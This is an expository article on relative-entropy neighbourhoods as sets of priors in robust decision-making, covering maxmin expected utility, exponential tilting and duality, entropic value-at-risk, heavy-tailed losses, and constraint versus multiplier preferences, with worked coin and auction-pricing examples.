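# Relative-entropy neighbourhoods as sets of priors in robust decisions and mechanism design

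## What is a relative-entropy neighbourhood, and what is it for?

A relative-entropy neighbourhood is the set of all probability distributions whose relative entropy (also called Kullback-Leibler divergence) from a chosen reference distribution is at most a fixed number. People use it when they have one probability estimate and do not fully trust it. They judge each option by its lowest expected payoff over the set and pick the option for which that payoff is highest. The idea came from statistics and control engineering, and economists have since applied it to macroeconomic policy, contracts and auctions.

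A seller has one object and uses a record of past sales to estimate a buyer's value for it, meaning the most the buyer would pay. The estimate is that this value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If that is right, the best take-it-or-leave-it price is 0.5, which half of all buyers accept, so expected revenue is 0.25. But the record may be short or out of date. The seller has no better estimate, but suspects that the truth is close to this one. *Revenue Comparisons of Auctions with Ambiguity Averse Sellers* (Baik and Hwang, 2022) studies a seller in this position. It calls the estimate the reference belief and treats it either as an approximation to the true distribution or as a focal point. Below, P is the reference belief and Q is any alternative distribution.

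### Risk, ambiguity and the worst case

Since Frank Knight in 1921, economists have distinguished risk from a deeper kind of uncertainty. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, define risk as "unknown outcomes with known probabilities", such as the toss of a coin known to be fair. They reserve "ambiguity" for not knowing how much weight to give each of several probability models, and "misspecification" for unknown flaws in a model's probabilities. Baik and Hwang use "ambiguity" for any doubt about the distribution. This wider sense is convenient for a seller who cannot tell which kind of doubt applies.

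The standard evidence that people treat the two differently is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. There are two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is not specified. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn at random from a specified urn is a specified colour. People tend to be indifferent between red and black within each urn, but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability of drawing black from urn B is consistent with these preferences. Preferring black from A to black from B implies that the chance of black in B is below one half, and the same preference for red implies that the chance of red in B is also below one half, but the two chances must add up to one.

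Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that reached its journal version in 1989, explained the pattern with a set of priors. The person has too little information about urn B to settle on one probability, so considers several, and values a bet at its lowest expected utility among them. If the set holds every chance of black from 0.4 to 0.6, and utility is simply money, then each bet on urn B is worth $40 and each bet on urn A is worth $50. This rule is maxmin expected utility. For an option f with utility u and a set of priors C, its value is

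V(f) = min over Q in C of E_Q[u(f)].

What they proved is that a short list of conditions on a person's preferences is equivalent to this rule. Most of the conditions are the usual ones, such as complete and transitive rankings. Two do the work:

- **Certainty independence.** Mixing two options with the same constant prize, in the same proportions, never reverses the ranking between them. Ordinary expected utility asks for this with any third option, constant or not.
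- **Uncertainty aversion.** If a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Urn B shows why the second condition is natural. Combining half a bet on black with half a bet on red gives a chance of winning of exactly one half whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is a hedge that a person who dislikes ambiguity has reason to want. The set C has to be closed and convex, and preferences determine it uniquely unless the person is indifferent to everything.

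The theorem does not determine which set a given person should have, and the choice matters a great deal. If C contains every possible mix of balls, a bet on urn B is worth nothing. Hansen and Sargent warn that attending only to bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in more normal conditions. A seller who allowed for every distribution of values would have no guaranteed revenue at any positive price. The seller therefore needs a set that contains more than one distribution but is much smaller than the set of all distributions, and a relative-entropy neighbourhood is one way to define such a set.

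### Relative entropy and the ball

For distributions over a finite list of outcomes i, the relative entropy of Q with respect to P is

D(Q‖P) = Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i).

It is the average, computed under Q, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio q_i / p_i. For continuous distributions an integral replaces the sum and a ratio of densities replaces q_i / p_i. D is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, let P be a fair coin and let Q give heads with probability 0.4. Then

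D(Q‖P) = 0.4 log(0.4/0.5) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) ≈ −0.0893 + 0.1094 ≈ 0.0201.

The relative-entropy neighbourhood, or KL ball, with radius η is the set of all Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ η. Around the fair coin, a radius of 0.0201 contains every coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the same interval as in the urn example. At η = 0 the ball contains only P, and the decision maker maximises ordinary expected utility. The ball is convex, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem requires. Using it as the set C gives what the online QuantEcon lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* calls constraint preferences. The closely related multiplier preferences penalise relative entropy instead of capping it.

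The coin carries straight over to the seller. At a price of 0.5, a sale is a fair coin toss under P. Now suppose low values are somewhat more common than the seller thought: the density is 1.2 below 0.5 and 0.8 above it. This Q is also at relative entropy 0.0201 from P, and it cuts the chance of a sale to 0.4 and expected revenue to 0.20. Nothing else in the ball is worse at that price, because sorting values into just two groups, buyers who accept and buyers who refuse, can only lower the relative entropy between two distributions. The payoff guarantee of the price 0.5 is therefore 0.20. A price of 0.45 does slightly better, with a guarantee of about 0.202, and it earns 0.2475 if P is right after all. The cautious seller shades the price down a little, at a cost of 0.0025 in expected revenue under P. (For payoffs that take more than two values the worst Q is a smooth reweighting of P, exponential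 in the payoff.)

Relative entropy is used to measure nearness mainly because it determines how fast evidence against P accumulates when another distribution is true. Suppose Q is true and someone records n independent draws. The log likelihood ratio of Q to P is a sum of n terms, each with expected value D(Q‖P), so its expected value is n × D(Q‖P). With the 0.4 coin, 50 tosses bring the expected total to about 1.0, which corresponds to odds of less than three to one in favour of the true coin. Reaching twenty to one by the same measure takes about 149 tosses. A coin with heads probability 0.45, half as far from fair, has D of about 0.0050 and needs roughly 600. A small ball around P therefore contains the alternatives that are hard to distinguish from P with a modest amount of data. *Robust estimation and control under commitment* uses relative entropy in this way to define a cloud of models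 that are hard to tell apart statistically from the decision maker's initial model.

Swapping the two distributions changes the value of D, so D is not a distance, despite the word "ball". For the coin the change is slight, with D(Q‖P) at 0.0201 and D(P‖Q) at 0.0204, but it can be large. When P gives an event probability 0.01 and Q gives it 0.9, QuantEcon computes D(Q‖P) ≈ 3.82, while D(P‖Q) ≈ 2.22. If P is a fair coin and Q a double-tailed one, D(Q‖P) = log 2 ≈ 0.69, but D(P‖Q) is infinite because Q gives heads probability zero and P does not. StatLect's *Kullback-Leibler divergence* notes that, in general, one direction can exist where the other is undefined. The neighbourhood uses D(Q‖P), which averages under the alternative Q. This is the right direction for someone who worries that data will come from Q while the plan assumes P.

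With this choice, D(Q‖P) is infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under P, so no ball of finite radius contains such a Q. Every Q in the ball is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. For the seller with values between 0 and 1, this excludes a buyer who would pay 1.2, which is harmless. The restriction matters more if the seller takes the raw record of, say, fifty past values as P, with weight one fiftieth on each. Every Q in the ball then only redistributes weight among those fifty values, however large the radius, so the seller never considers a value lower than any on record.

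The ball also doesn't, by itself, account for the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiment, which motivated sets of priors. Baik and Hwang, drawing on a 2006 theorem by Maccheroni and coauthors, point out that a decision maker who uses such a neighbourhood is indifferent between any two options with the same distribution of outcomes under P. If the ball is centred on the joint distribution of draws from both urns, with P at fifty-fifty for each, the decision maker is indifferent between betting on A and betting on B. The usual preference reappears only if urn A's known composition is held fixed and urn B's alone can vary. So a relative-entropy neighbourhood treats every probability in P as equally open to doubt unless the modeller specifies that some are known. Similarly, in their work on auctions, Baik and Hwang also consider smaller sets in which the seller is sure that the bidders' values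 are independent.

Sets of priors can also be defined in other ways. Hansen and Sargent list relative entropy as one member of a family of divergences, each built from a different convex function of the likelihood ratio. Baik and Hwang describe a contamination set, in which the true distribution is a mixture that puts weight 1 − η on P and weight η on any distribution absolutely continuous with respect to P.

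### Where the idea came from

Kullback and Leibler introduced relative entropy in *On information and sufficiency* (1951) as a generalisation of Shannon's definition of information. They were working on statistical discrimination, the problem of telling which of two populations a sample came from, and were not concerned with caution or worst cases.

That part came from control engineering. In *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, Jacobson (1973) solved two problems in which the controller of a noisy system is judged by the expected value of an exponential of the cost, which gives large costs more than proportional weight. He showed that the resulting controllers match the solutions of deterministic games, so a controller that trusts its model but has an attitude to risk behaves as if it were playing against another party. Whittle (1981) generalised the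 result, using a single number to measure aversion to risk.

Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty*, brought this work into economics, and QuantEcon takes the terms "constraint preferences" and "multiplier preferences" from them. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, limited departures from an approximating model by their relative entropy and related the resulting games to Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule and to the engineers' risk-sensitive criterion. Control theorists still use such sets. Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, let an adversary choose the noise distribution in a linear system from a divergence ball around a normal distribution. They proved that when the divergence is relative entropy, the worst-case noise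 is also normal but more variable.

### Auctions and mechanisms

A posted price is the simplest selling mechanism, a mechanism being any set of rules that maps what participants report or do to an allocation and payments. Each buyer has a private value v: the buyer knows it, the seller does not, and other people's information would not change it. Suppose a mechanism asks buyers to report their values, and let x(r) be the chance that a report of r wins the object and t(r) the expected payment. The mechanism is incentive compatible if honesty is always at least as good as any other report,

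v x(v) − t(v) ≥ v x(r) − t(r) for every v and r,

and it meets the participation constraint if v x(v) − t(v) ≥ 0, so that nobody would rather stay away. A posted price p passes both tests, since a buyer simply accepts when v is at least p. With several bidders, x and t are averages over the rivals' values, so whether a mechanism passes can depend on what the bidders believe.

The discussion below uses four auction formats, and the highest bid wins in each. The last column gives the equilibrium bid of a bidder with value 0.6 who faces one rival, when both values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. These bids come from substituting that distribution into the general formulas that Baik and Hwang set out.

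| Format | Who pays what | Bid at value 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | The winner pays the winning bid | 0.30 |
| Second-price | The winner pays the rival's bid | 0.60 |
| All-pay | Both bidders pay their own bids | 0.18 |
| War of attrition | Both bidders pay the lower bid | 0.32 |

The bids differ, but in all four this bidder's expected payment is 0.18 and the seller's expected revenue is one third. This is an instance of revenue equivalence, which Roger Myerson established in 1981. When risk-neutral bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, any two auctions raise the same expected revenue if they always give the object to the bidder with the highest value and take nothing on average from a bidder with value zero.

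The formats raise the same revenue on average under P, but their revenues differ for particular pairs of values. When the two values are 0.6 and 0.2, the first-price auction brings in 0.30, the second-price auction 0.20 and the war of attrition about 0.05. When they are 0.6 and 0.5, the figures are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.39. Under another Q in the ball, these differences may not average out, even if the bidders bid as before. If they don't, a seller who doubts P has a reason to prefer one format to another.

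## How is the worst case inside the neighbourhood found?

To compare two prices or two auction formats, a cautious seller needs the lowest expected payoff of each over the whole ball. For a bet on a coin the search is easy, because an alternative to P is a single number, the chance of heads. When values are continuous, an alternative is an entire density function, and the ball contains infinitely many of them. Duality, a standard technique of convex optimisation, reduces this to a search over one number. If u is the payoff of an option, then

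min over Q in the ball of E_Q[u] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_P[exp(−u/λ)] − λη }.

P is the only distribution on the right side. At λ = 0 the expression stands for its limit, which is the lowest payoff possible under P. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved the formula for both discrete and continuous distributions. They minimise losses, so their signs are reversed. Their proof requires only that the expectation on the right be finite for some λ, which is true for every bounded payoff.

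### Exponential tilting

Suppose an imaginary opponent chooses Q to hurt the decision maker but pays a price λ for each unit of relative entropy. The opponent minimises E_Q[u] + λD(Q‖P). For a finite list of outcomes, let m_i = q_i/p_i be the likelihood ratio of outcome i. Moving a tiny amount of probability from outcome i to outcome j changes the opponent's total, per unit moved, by

(u_j + λ log m_j) − (u_i + λ log m_i).

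If this were not zero, a small move in one direction or the other would lower the total. At the minimum, therefore, u_i + λ log m_i is the same for every outcome. Solving for m_i, and using the fact that the new probabilities add up to one, gives

m_i = exp(−u_i/λ) / E_P[exp(−u/λ)].

This reweighting is called exponential tilting, and Q_λ below is the tilted distribution. Tilting shifts probability from high payoffs to low ones, more strongly when λ is small. Two outcomes with the same payoff keep their relative odds, because changing those odds would not lower the expected payoff. QuantEcon derives the same weights for a finite list of outcomes with Lagrange multipliers, and Hu and Hong derive them for densities by setting the derivative of a functional to zero.

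### Why the formula is exact

The argument so far shows what a minimum must look like. A full proof needs only one identity, which holds for any Q with finite relative entropy:

E_Q[u] + λD(Q‖P) = −λ log E_P[exp(−u/λ)] + λD(Q‖Q_λ).

The proof of this identity splits the log likelihood ratio of Q to P into the log ratio of Q to Q_λ plus the log ratio of Q_λ to P. The second part equals −u/λ − log E_P[exp(−u/λ)] by the definition of the tilt. Averaging under Q and multiplying by λ gives the identity. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) uses it to prove in one line that the tilt is the opponent's only best choice, because the last term is zero when Q equals Q_λ and positive otherwise. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) describes the result as essentially Gibbs's principle from statistical physics, and *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) cites Donsker and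 Varadhan (1975) for the general version.

Dropping the last term leaves a floor under the expected payoff:

E_Q[u] ≥ −λ log E_P[exp(−u/λ)] − λD(Q‖P).

*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) uses a bound of this type to put an upper limit on the expected loss of a statistical estimator when its model is wrong. For any Q in the ball, D(Q‖P) is at most η, so E_Q[u] is at least −λ log E_P[exp(−u/λ)] − λη for every λ > 0. The worst-case expected utility is therefore at least the highest of these lower bounds, which is the right side of the duality formula.

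The worst case equals the floor if some Q in the ball reaches it. If λ is chosen so that the tilted distribution Q_λ lies on the edge of the ball, with D(Q_λ‖P) = η, every inequality above becomes an equality and Q_λ is the worst case. Such a λ nearly always exists for a payoff that varies and has a finite lower limit. As λ falls from infinity towards zero, the relative entropy of Q_λ rises steadily from zero. It rises without limit if the lowest payoff has probability zero under P. If the lowest payoff has a positive probability κ, the relative entropy approaches log(1/κ), and a radius of that size or more is treated separately below.

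The same tilts also give the smallest relative entropy needed to lower an expected payoff to a given level. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the expected loss must rise to a target below the maximum loss. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) proves that the nearest distribution to P that meets this target is an exponential tilt, and that exactly one strength of tilt meets it.

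### The coin worked through

Take a bet that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, with η = 0.0201. (The figures below use the unrounded radius, 0.020136.) The tilted chance of heads is

exp(−1/λ) / (1 + exp(−1/λ)).

The edge of the ball is at a chance of 0.4, so exp(−1/λ) must equal 2/3. This gives λ = 1/log(1.5) ≈ 2.47. The penalised value is

−λ log[(1 + 2/3)/2] = 2.466 × 0.1823 ≈ 0.450,

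and subtracting λη ≈ 0.050 leaves 0.400, which is the expected payoff of the bet at a 0.4 chance of heads. The opponent's balance condition holds too. For heads, u + λ log m is 1 + 2.466 × log 0.8 ≈ 0.450, and for tails it is 0 + 2.466 × log 1.2 ≈ 0.450.

The number λ is also the rate at which the guarantee falls as the radius η grows, so adding 0.001 to η lowers the coin's guarantee by about 0.001 × λ, or 0.0025. The guarantee falls fastest at small radii, so the first small doubts about P lower it the most relative to their size.

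Each option has its own λ. For the seller of the previous section, the worst case has λ ≈ 1.23 at a price of 0.5 and λ ≈ 1.12 at a price of 0.45. A calculation that compares many options has to solve for λ many times. *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity* (2025) meets this difficulty when comparing random outcomes at every candidate threshold, and avoids it by fixing λ in advance instead of η. Hu and Hong instead treat λ as one more decision variable. The seller would then maximise over the price and λ together, with no inner search over distributions. (The numerical methods for larger problems belong to robust optimisation, discussed later.)

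The search for λ also has an upper limit. The penalised value never exceeds the mean payoff under P, so the expression to be maximised is at most E_P[u] − λη. Once λ exceeds the gap between the mean and the lowest payoff, divided by η, the expression is below the lowest payoff, which is its value at λ = 0. For the coin, the maximising λ cannot exceed 0.5/0.0201, or about 25. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses the same kind of limit, a range divided by a radius, in sequential decision problems.

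### When the radius reaches the lowest payoff

A larger ball includes more heavily biased coins, so the guarantee of the bet falls as η grows. It is about 0.048 at η = 0.5, about 0.019 at η = 0.6, and exactly 0 at η = log 2 ≈ 0.693. The ball includes the coin that always lands tails once η reaches log 2, which is that coin's relative entropy from a fair one. From that radius on, the guarantee stays at 0 and the best λ is 0.

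Hu and Hong prove that, in general, λ = 0 is optimal exactly when η ≥ log(1/κ), where κ is the probability of the lowest payoff under P. The worst case is then P conditioned on the lowest payoff, so every better outcome has probability zero. Melo (2026) overlooks this case in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, writing that every positive radius has a positive optimal λ.

The threshold can be low. If a buyer's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the buyer refuses a price p with probability p, so the seller's guarantee disappears once η reaches log(1/p). This happens at a radius of 0.105 for a price of 0.9 and at 1.61 for a price of 0.2. A seller who greatly distrusts the estimate can therefore guarantee some revenue only by charging a low price. If P is instead the empirical distribution of fifty distinct past values, a radius of log 50 ≈ 3.91 is enough to put all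 the weight on the lowest one.

### The small-radius rule

When the ball is small, the guarantee depends almost entirely on the payoff's mean and variance under P. QuantEcon expands the penalised value in cumulants, quantities built from the moments of a distribution. The first two are the mean μ and the variance σ², so for large λ

−λ log E_P[exp(−u/λ)] ≈ μ − σ²/(2λ).

The problem is then to maximise μ − σ²/(2λ) − λη. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = σ/√(2η), and substituting this back gives

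guarantee ≈ μ − √(2ησ²).

The square root can be derived from the example of a coin with heads probability q. *Information Gap and Feasibility-Aware Inference in Binomial Logistic Mixtures* (2026) shows that changing this probability by a small amount d produces a relative entropy of about d²/(2q(1−q)), where q(1−q) is the variance of a bet that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Because relative entropy grows with the square of d, a limit of η allows a change proportional to √η. With q = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the approximation gives 0.0200, and the exact value is 0.0201.

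For a normally distributed payoff, the rule is exact at every radius because all cumulants after the second are zero. The tilt lowers the mean by σ√(2η) and leaves the variance unchanged. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) also obtains a standard deviation divided by √(2r) as the optimal multiplier, where r is the radius. These results require the payoff to be linear in the uncertain quantity. When costs are quadratic in the noise, as in the control problem of Taşkesen and coauthors, the tilt also changes the variance.

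Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, use the rule, which they credit to Lam, in place of the exact worst case. They apply it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial which actions bring higher rewards over time. At each step they value the next state at its mean minus √(2η) standard deviations. They prove that the resulting values differ from the exact robust ones by at most γη/(1−γ) times the range of the values, where γ is the discount factor applied to the next period. The proof requires γ(1 + √(2η)) to be below one. If γ = 0.9, the radius η must be below about 0.006, although they report that the results often hold at much larger radii.

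The rule is less reliable for lopsided payoffs. The table compares it with the exact guarantee at η = 0.0201 for four payoffs between 0 and 1. The last column gives a cruder lower bound, explained below.

| Payoff under P | Mean | Exact guarantee | Small-radius rule | Pinsker bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0 with equal chances | 0.500 | 0.4000 | 0.3997 | 0.3997 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.4422 | 0.4421 | 0.3997 |
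| 1 with chance 0.99, otherwise 0 | 0.990 | 0.9642 | 0.9700 | 0.8897 |
| 1 with chance 0.01, otherwise 0 | 0.010 | 0 | −0.0100 | −0.0903 |

The rule underestimates the loss from ambiguity for the nearly safe bet in the third row, giving 0.020 when the true figure is 0.026. Making a rare bad outcome more likely takes little relative entropy, which the variance does not capture. Adding the next term of the expansion, η times the third central moment divided by 3σ², accounts for this and lowers the estimate of the worst-case expected value to 0.9635.

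The last row shows a worse error. A ticket with one chance in a hundred of paying 1 cannot be worth less than nothing, but the rule values it at −0.01, below having no ticket. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, criticise mean and standard deviation criteria in general because they can rank an option below another that is never better. The exact guarantee is 0 because the ticket pays nothing with probability 0.99, so log(1/κ) is about 0.010, which is inside the radius.

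### A bound that needs only the range

A modeller sometimes knows the highest and lowest possible payoff and little else. Let H be the difference between them. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality, which Hu and Hong quote from a 2002 survey by Gibbs and Su, states that twice the square of this distance is at most D(Q‖P). Within the ball, the distance is therefore at most √(η/2). Turning P into Q means moving only that much probability from some outcomes to others, and each unit moved lowers the expected payoff by at most H. Hence

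E_P[u] − guarantee ≤ H√(η/2).

For the coin, H is 1 and the bound is 0.1003, while the actual loss is 0.1000. The two are close because a payoff with range H has a variance of at most H²/4, and an even bet between the two extremes has exactly that variance. Putting H²/4 into the small-radius rule gives the bound, H√(η/2), exactly. The other rows of the table show how far the bound exceeds the actual loss when the variance is smaller. The bound also becomes useless at large radii. At η = 0.5, it gives the coin a guarantee of 0, while the true guarantee is 0.048.

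### Entropic value-at-risk

Researchers in finance arrived at the same quantity by another route. Value-at-risk at a confidence level of 95% is roughly the loss that a portfolio exceeds only 5% of the time. Writing X for the loss and α for the remaining 5%, Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, looked for an upper bound on it that is easy to compute. Chernoff's inequality states that, for any s > 0,

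P(X ≥ t) ≤ exp(−st) E_P[exp(sX)].

Setting the right side equal to α and solving for t gives t = (1/s) log(E_P[exp(sX)]/α). The smallest such t over all s > 0 is the entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR. Substitute λ for 1/s, η for −log α and −u for X, and it becomes

min over λ > 0 of { λ log E_P[exp(−u/λ)] + λη },

which is minus the payoff guarantee. A relative-entropy ball of radius η and an EVaR at confidence level 1 − exp(−η) are thus the same criterion. Ahmadi-Javid proved the correspondence for bounded variables, and *Addendum to: Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) extended it to all those with finite exponential moments of every order. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, describes the measure, in terms of utility, as a supremum over exponential criteria adjusted for the confidence level, which is the maximum over λ in the duality formula.

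A 95% confidence level corresponds to a radius of about 3.0, more than four times the radius needed to reduce the coin's guarantee to zero. The radius of 0.0201 corresponds to a confidence level of only 2%. Levels that sound ordinary in risk management therefore describe very large neighbourhoods. By Chernoff's inequality, the chance under P that the payoff is strictly below the guarantee is at most exp(−η). This bound is informative at a radius of 3.0, where it is 5%, but nearly uninformative at 0.0201, where it is 98%.

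EVaR depends only on the payoff's distribution under P, because P enters the formula only through E_P[exp(−u/λ)]. This explains the indifference, noted earlier, between bets on Ellsberg's two urns. Ahmadi-Javid also proved a converse, that two distributions with the same EVaR at every confidence level are identical. The guarantees at all radii therefore determine the payoff's whole distribution under P.

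EVaR is also a coherent risk measure, in finance terms. For guarantees, this means that adding a sure amount to a payoff adds the same amount to its guarantee, doubling the payoff doubles the guarantee, and a payoff that is never lower than another has at least as high a guarantee. The guarantee of two payoffs held together is at least the sum of their separate guarantees, because the Q that is worst for one may not be worst for the other.

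A better-known coherent measure is conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst α share of losses. It does not depend on outcomes outside that share, so improving only the good outcomes leaves it unchanged. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti show that EVaR usually does change, because the tilt keeps some weight on every outcome. The exception they identify is a variable whose worst value has probability α or more. With α = exp(−η), this condition is equivalent to η ≥ log(1/κ). The one-in-a-hundred ticket meets it at η = 0.0201, so its guarantee stays at 0 even if the prize rises from 1 to 1,000.

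The minimisation over λ has an explicit solution for some distributions. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* gives formulas for the Poisson, gamma, Laplace and several other distributions, using the Lambert function, which solves w·exp(w) = x for w.

### Losses with heavy tails

The duality formula requires E_P[exp(X/λ)] to be finite for some λ, where X is the loss. Some common distributions don't meet this condition, including the log-normal, even though all its moments are finite. Hu and Hong show that the worst-case expected loss is then infinite at every positive radius.

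A direct construction shows why. Mix P with a small weight ε on P conditioned on the loss exceeding some high level t. Because relative entropy is convex, the mixture is at most ε log(1/P(X > t)) away from P. The opponent can therefore afford

ε = η / log(1/P(X > t)),

and for a loss that is never negative the expected loss is then at least εt. What matters is whether t grows faster than log(1/P(X > t)). If the chance of exceeding t falls exponentially, the two grow in proportion and the damage stays limited. An exponentially distributed loss with mean 1 has a worst-case mean of about 1.21 at η = 0.0201. If the loss has no finite exponential moment, the ratio of t to log(1/P(X > t)) takes arbitrarily large values, and so does the expected loss.

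Suppose the chance of a loss above t is 1/t² for every t from 1 upwards, so the mean under P is 2. At the same radius, if t is a million, the opponent can set ε as high as about 0.0007, which makes the expected loss more than 700. If t is a billion, the expected loss exceeds 480,000. Making a catastrophe of that size slightly more likely adds very little relative entropy, so very few observations would contradict the change.

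The size of the ball does not affect whether the worst case is finite. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, prove the closely related result that the norms built from EVaR define the same space of random variables at every confidence level. Only the tail of losses matters, because exp(−u/λ) is close to zero for very large gains. A seller whose revenue cannot fall below zero therefore never faces an infinite worst case, but an insurer or a bank may.

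This difficulty can be easy to miss when P comes from data. If P is the empirical distribution of fifty past losses, every exponential moment is finite, and the formula gives a finite number no larger than the largest recorded loss. If the true distribution is heavy-tailed, that number grows without limit as more losses are recorded.

Using a different measure of nearness does not necessarily make the worst case finite. Hu and Hong prove that it remains infinite under any measure that relative entropy bounds from above in a suitable way, including total variation and the Hellinger distance. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, study a set based on the cost of transporting probability from one place to another, with an entropy term added. They similarly find that the worst case is finite if the loss has a light tail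 in the relevant sense, and infinite otherwise.

As a remedy, Hu and Hong suggest limiting the likelihood ratio directly, so that no outcome becomes more than, say, twenty times as likely as under P. Melo shows that such a cap alone makes the worst case equal to conditional value-at-risk. For the loss with tail 1/t², a cap of twenty gives the average of the worst 5% of losses, about 8.9. Combining the cap with a relative-entropy ball cannot raise this figure, but it is less convenient, since Hu and Hong expect that computing the worst case under both restrictions may require simulation.

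Melo also analyses the Cressie–Read divergences, which replace the logarithm with a power k of the likelihood ratio. For k above 1, the worst case is finite if the loss has a finite moment of order k/(k−1). The loss with tail 1/t² fails this condition for k = 2, which needs a finite variance, but meets it for k = 3, which needs only a finite moment of order 1.5.

Another option is to change P itself. In *Distributionally robust decision-making under ambiguity*, Yoshioka, Tsujimura and colleagues plan the diversion of river water under uncertain flows, a problem that needs finite exponential moments to have a solution. Their reference model multiplies the frequency of large jumps in flow by an exponentially decreasing factor, which makes exponential moments finite up to a known limit. Capping the loss also makes the worst case finite, but its value then depends heavily on the cap. In the example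 above, the worst case is above 700 with a cap of a million and above 480,000 with a cap of a billion, although the mean under P is almost exactly 2 in both cases.

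## Is a fixed neighbourhood the same attitude as a penalty?

The opponent who pays a price λ for each unit of relative entropy was only a device for finding the worst case in the ball. The same opponent can also define a decision rule. Constraint preferences hold the radius η fixed, and λ then differs from option to option. Multiplier preferences hold λ fixed and rank each option by its penalised value,

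M(u) = min over Q of { E_Q[u] + λD(Q‖P) } = −λ log E_P[exp(−u/λ)].

For a single decision, the two rules can lead to the same choice. By the duality formula, the guarantee of an option is the highest value of M(u) − λη over all λ. If the seller maximises this expression over the price and λ together and gets a price p* and a positive λ*, then p* also maximises the penalised value at λ*, because λ*η is the same for every price. For example, the seller with values uniform between 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.0201 should charge about 0.448, with λ* about 1.11. A seller who instead penalises relative entropy at a rate of 1.11 should charge the same price.

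This match depends on choosing λ after looking at the problem. Someone who uses the same λ for every problem behaves quite differently from someone who uses the same η.

### What happens when the stakes change

We return to the bet on a fair coin and vary the prize, which is measured in utility. The ball has radius 0.0201 and the penalty weight is 2.47, so both rules have the same worst-case coin when the prize is 1.

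| Prize | Value with the ball | λ that matches the ball | Value with the penalty | D(Q‖P) of the worst case with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.247 | 0.0495 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.47 | 0.45 | 0.0201 |
| 10 | 4 | 24.7 | 1.67 | 0.607 |
| 100 | 40 | 247 | 1.71 | 0.693 |

With the ball, the worst chance of heads is 0.4 whatever the prize, so the value of the bet is proportional to the prize. With the penalty, a larger prize gives the opponent more to gain from each unit of relative entropy, while the penalty per unit stays the same. At a prize of 10, the opponent lowers the chance of heads to 1.7%. The value of the bet under the penalty cannot exceed λ log 2, or about 1.71, so a person with this λ would take a sure 2 over a coin toss for a million. At a prize of 0.1, the penalty takes only 1% off the expected payoff, while the ball takes off 20%.

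The seller has the same problem. If the object becomes ten times as valuable, so that values are uniform between 0 and 10, the seller with the ball multiplies the price by ten and charges 4.48. The seller with λ = 1.11 charges 2.30. If P is right, expected revenue is then 1.77 instead of 2.47. (Merely quoting prices in a different currency does no harm, provided the seller converts λ as well, since λ is in the same units as the payoff.)

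The two rules also differ on small bets. Suppose someone can buy or sell any amount of the coin bet at 0.45 per unit of prize. With the ball, a buyer values each unit at 0.40 and a seller values the liability at 0.60, so this person does not trade at that price or any other between 0.40 and 0.60. With the penalty, the person buys about 0.49 units, because for small amounts the deduction for ambiguity grows with the square of the amount and the expected gain of 0.05 per unit outweighs it. QuantEcon shows the same difference with indifference curves for consumption in two states. Under constraint preferences, the curve has a kink where consumption is equal in both states, because the worst-case probabilities jump there from one side of P to the other. Under multiplier preferences, the curve is smooth. At any point where consumption is unequal, the two curves touch for a suitable η and λ. With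 logarithmic utility, equal chances and consumption of 3 and 1, QuantEcon uses η = 0.036 and λ = 2.

The stakes example favours the ball if the doubt is about the coin, since a larger prize is no evidence of how the coin is weighted. *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016), a set of slides by Hansen and Sargent, argues similarly that a plausible radius can be chosen using the link between relative entropy and how well data can distinguish two models, whereas choosing a plausible λ requires consulting the utility function, the available plans and P itself. The slides call the constraint problem "the one we are really interested in" and treat the multiplier problem as a step towards solving it. One fixes λ, solves the multiplier problem, computes the relative entropy of the worst case, and tries another λ if that entropy differs from η.

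Applied work has mostly used the penalty rather than the ball. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, observes that economists use multiplier preferences in applications because they are easier to work with. The penalty also has some merit as a description of doubt. With the ball, a Q just inside the edge counts as fully plausible and a Q just outside it counts as impossible, yet few people who distrust an estimate could say where that edge lies.

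### Variational preferences

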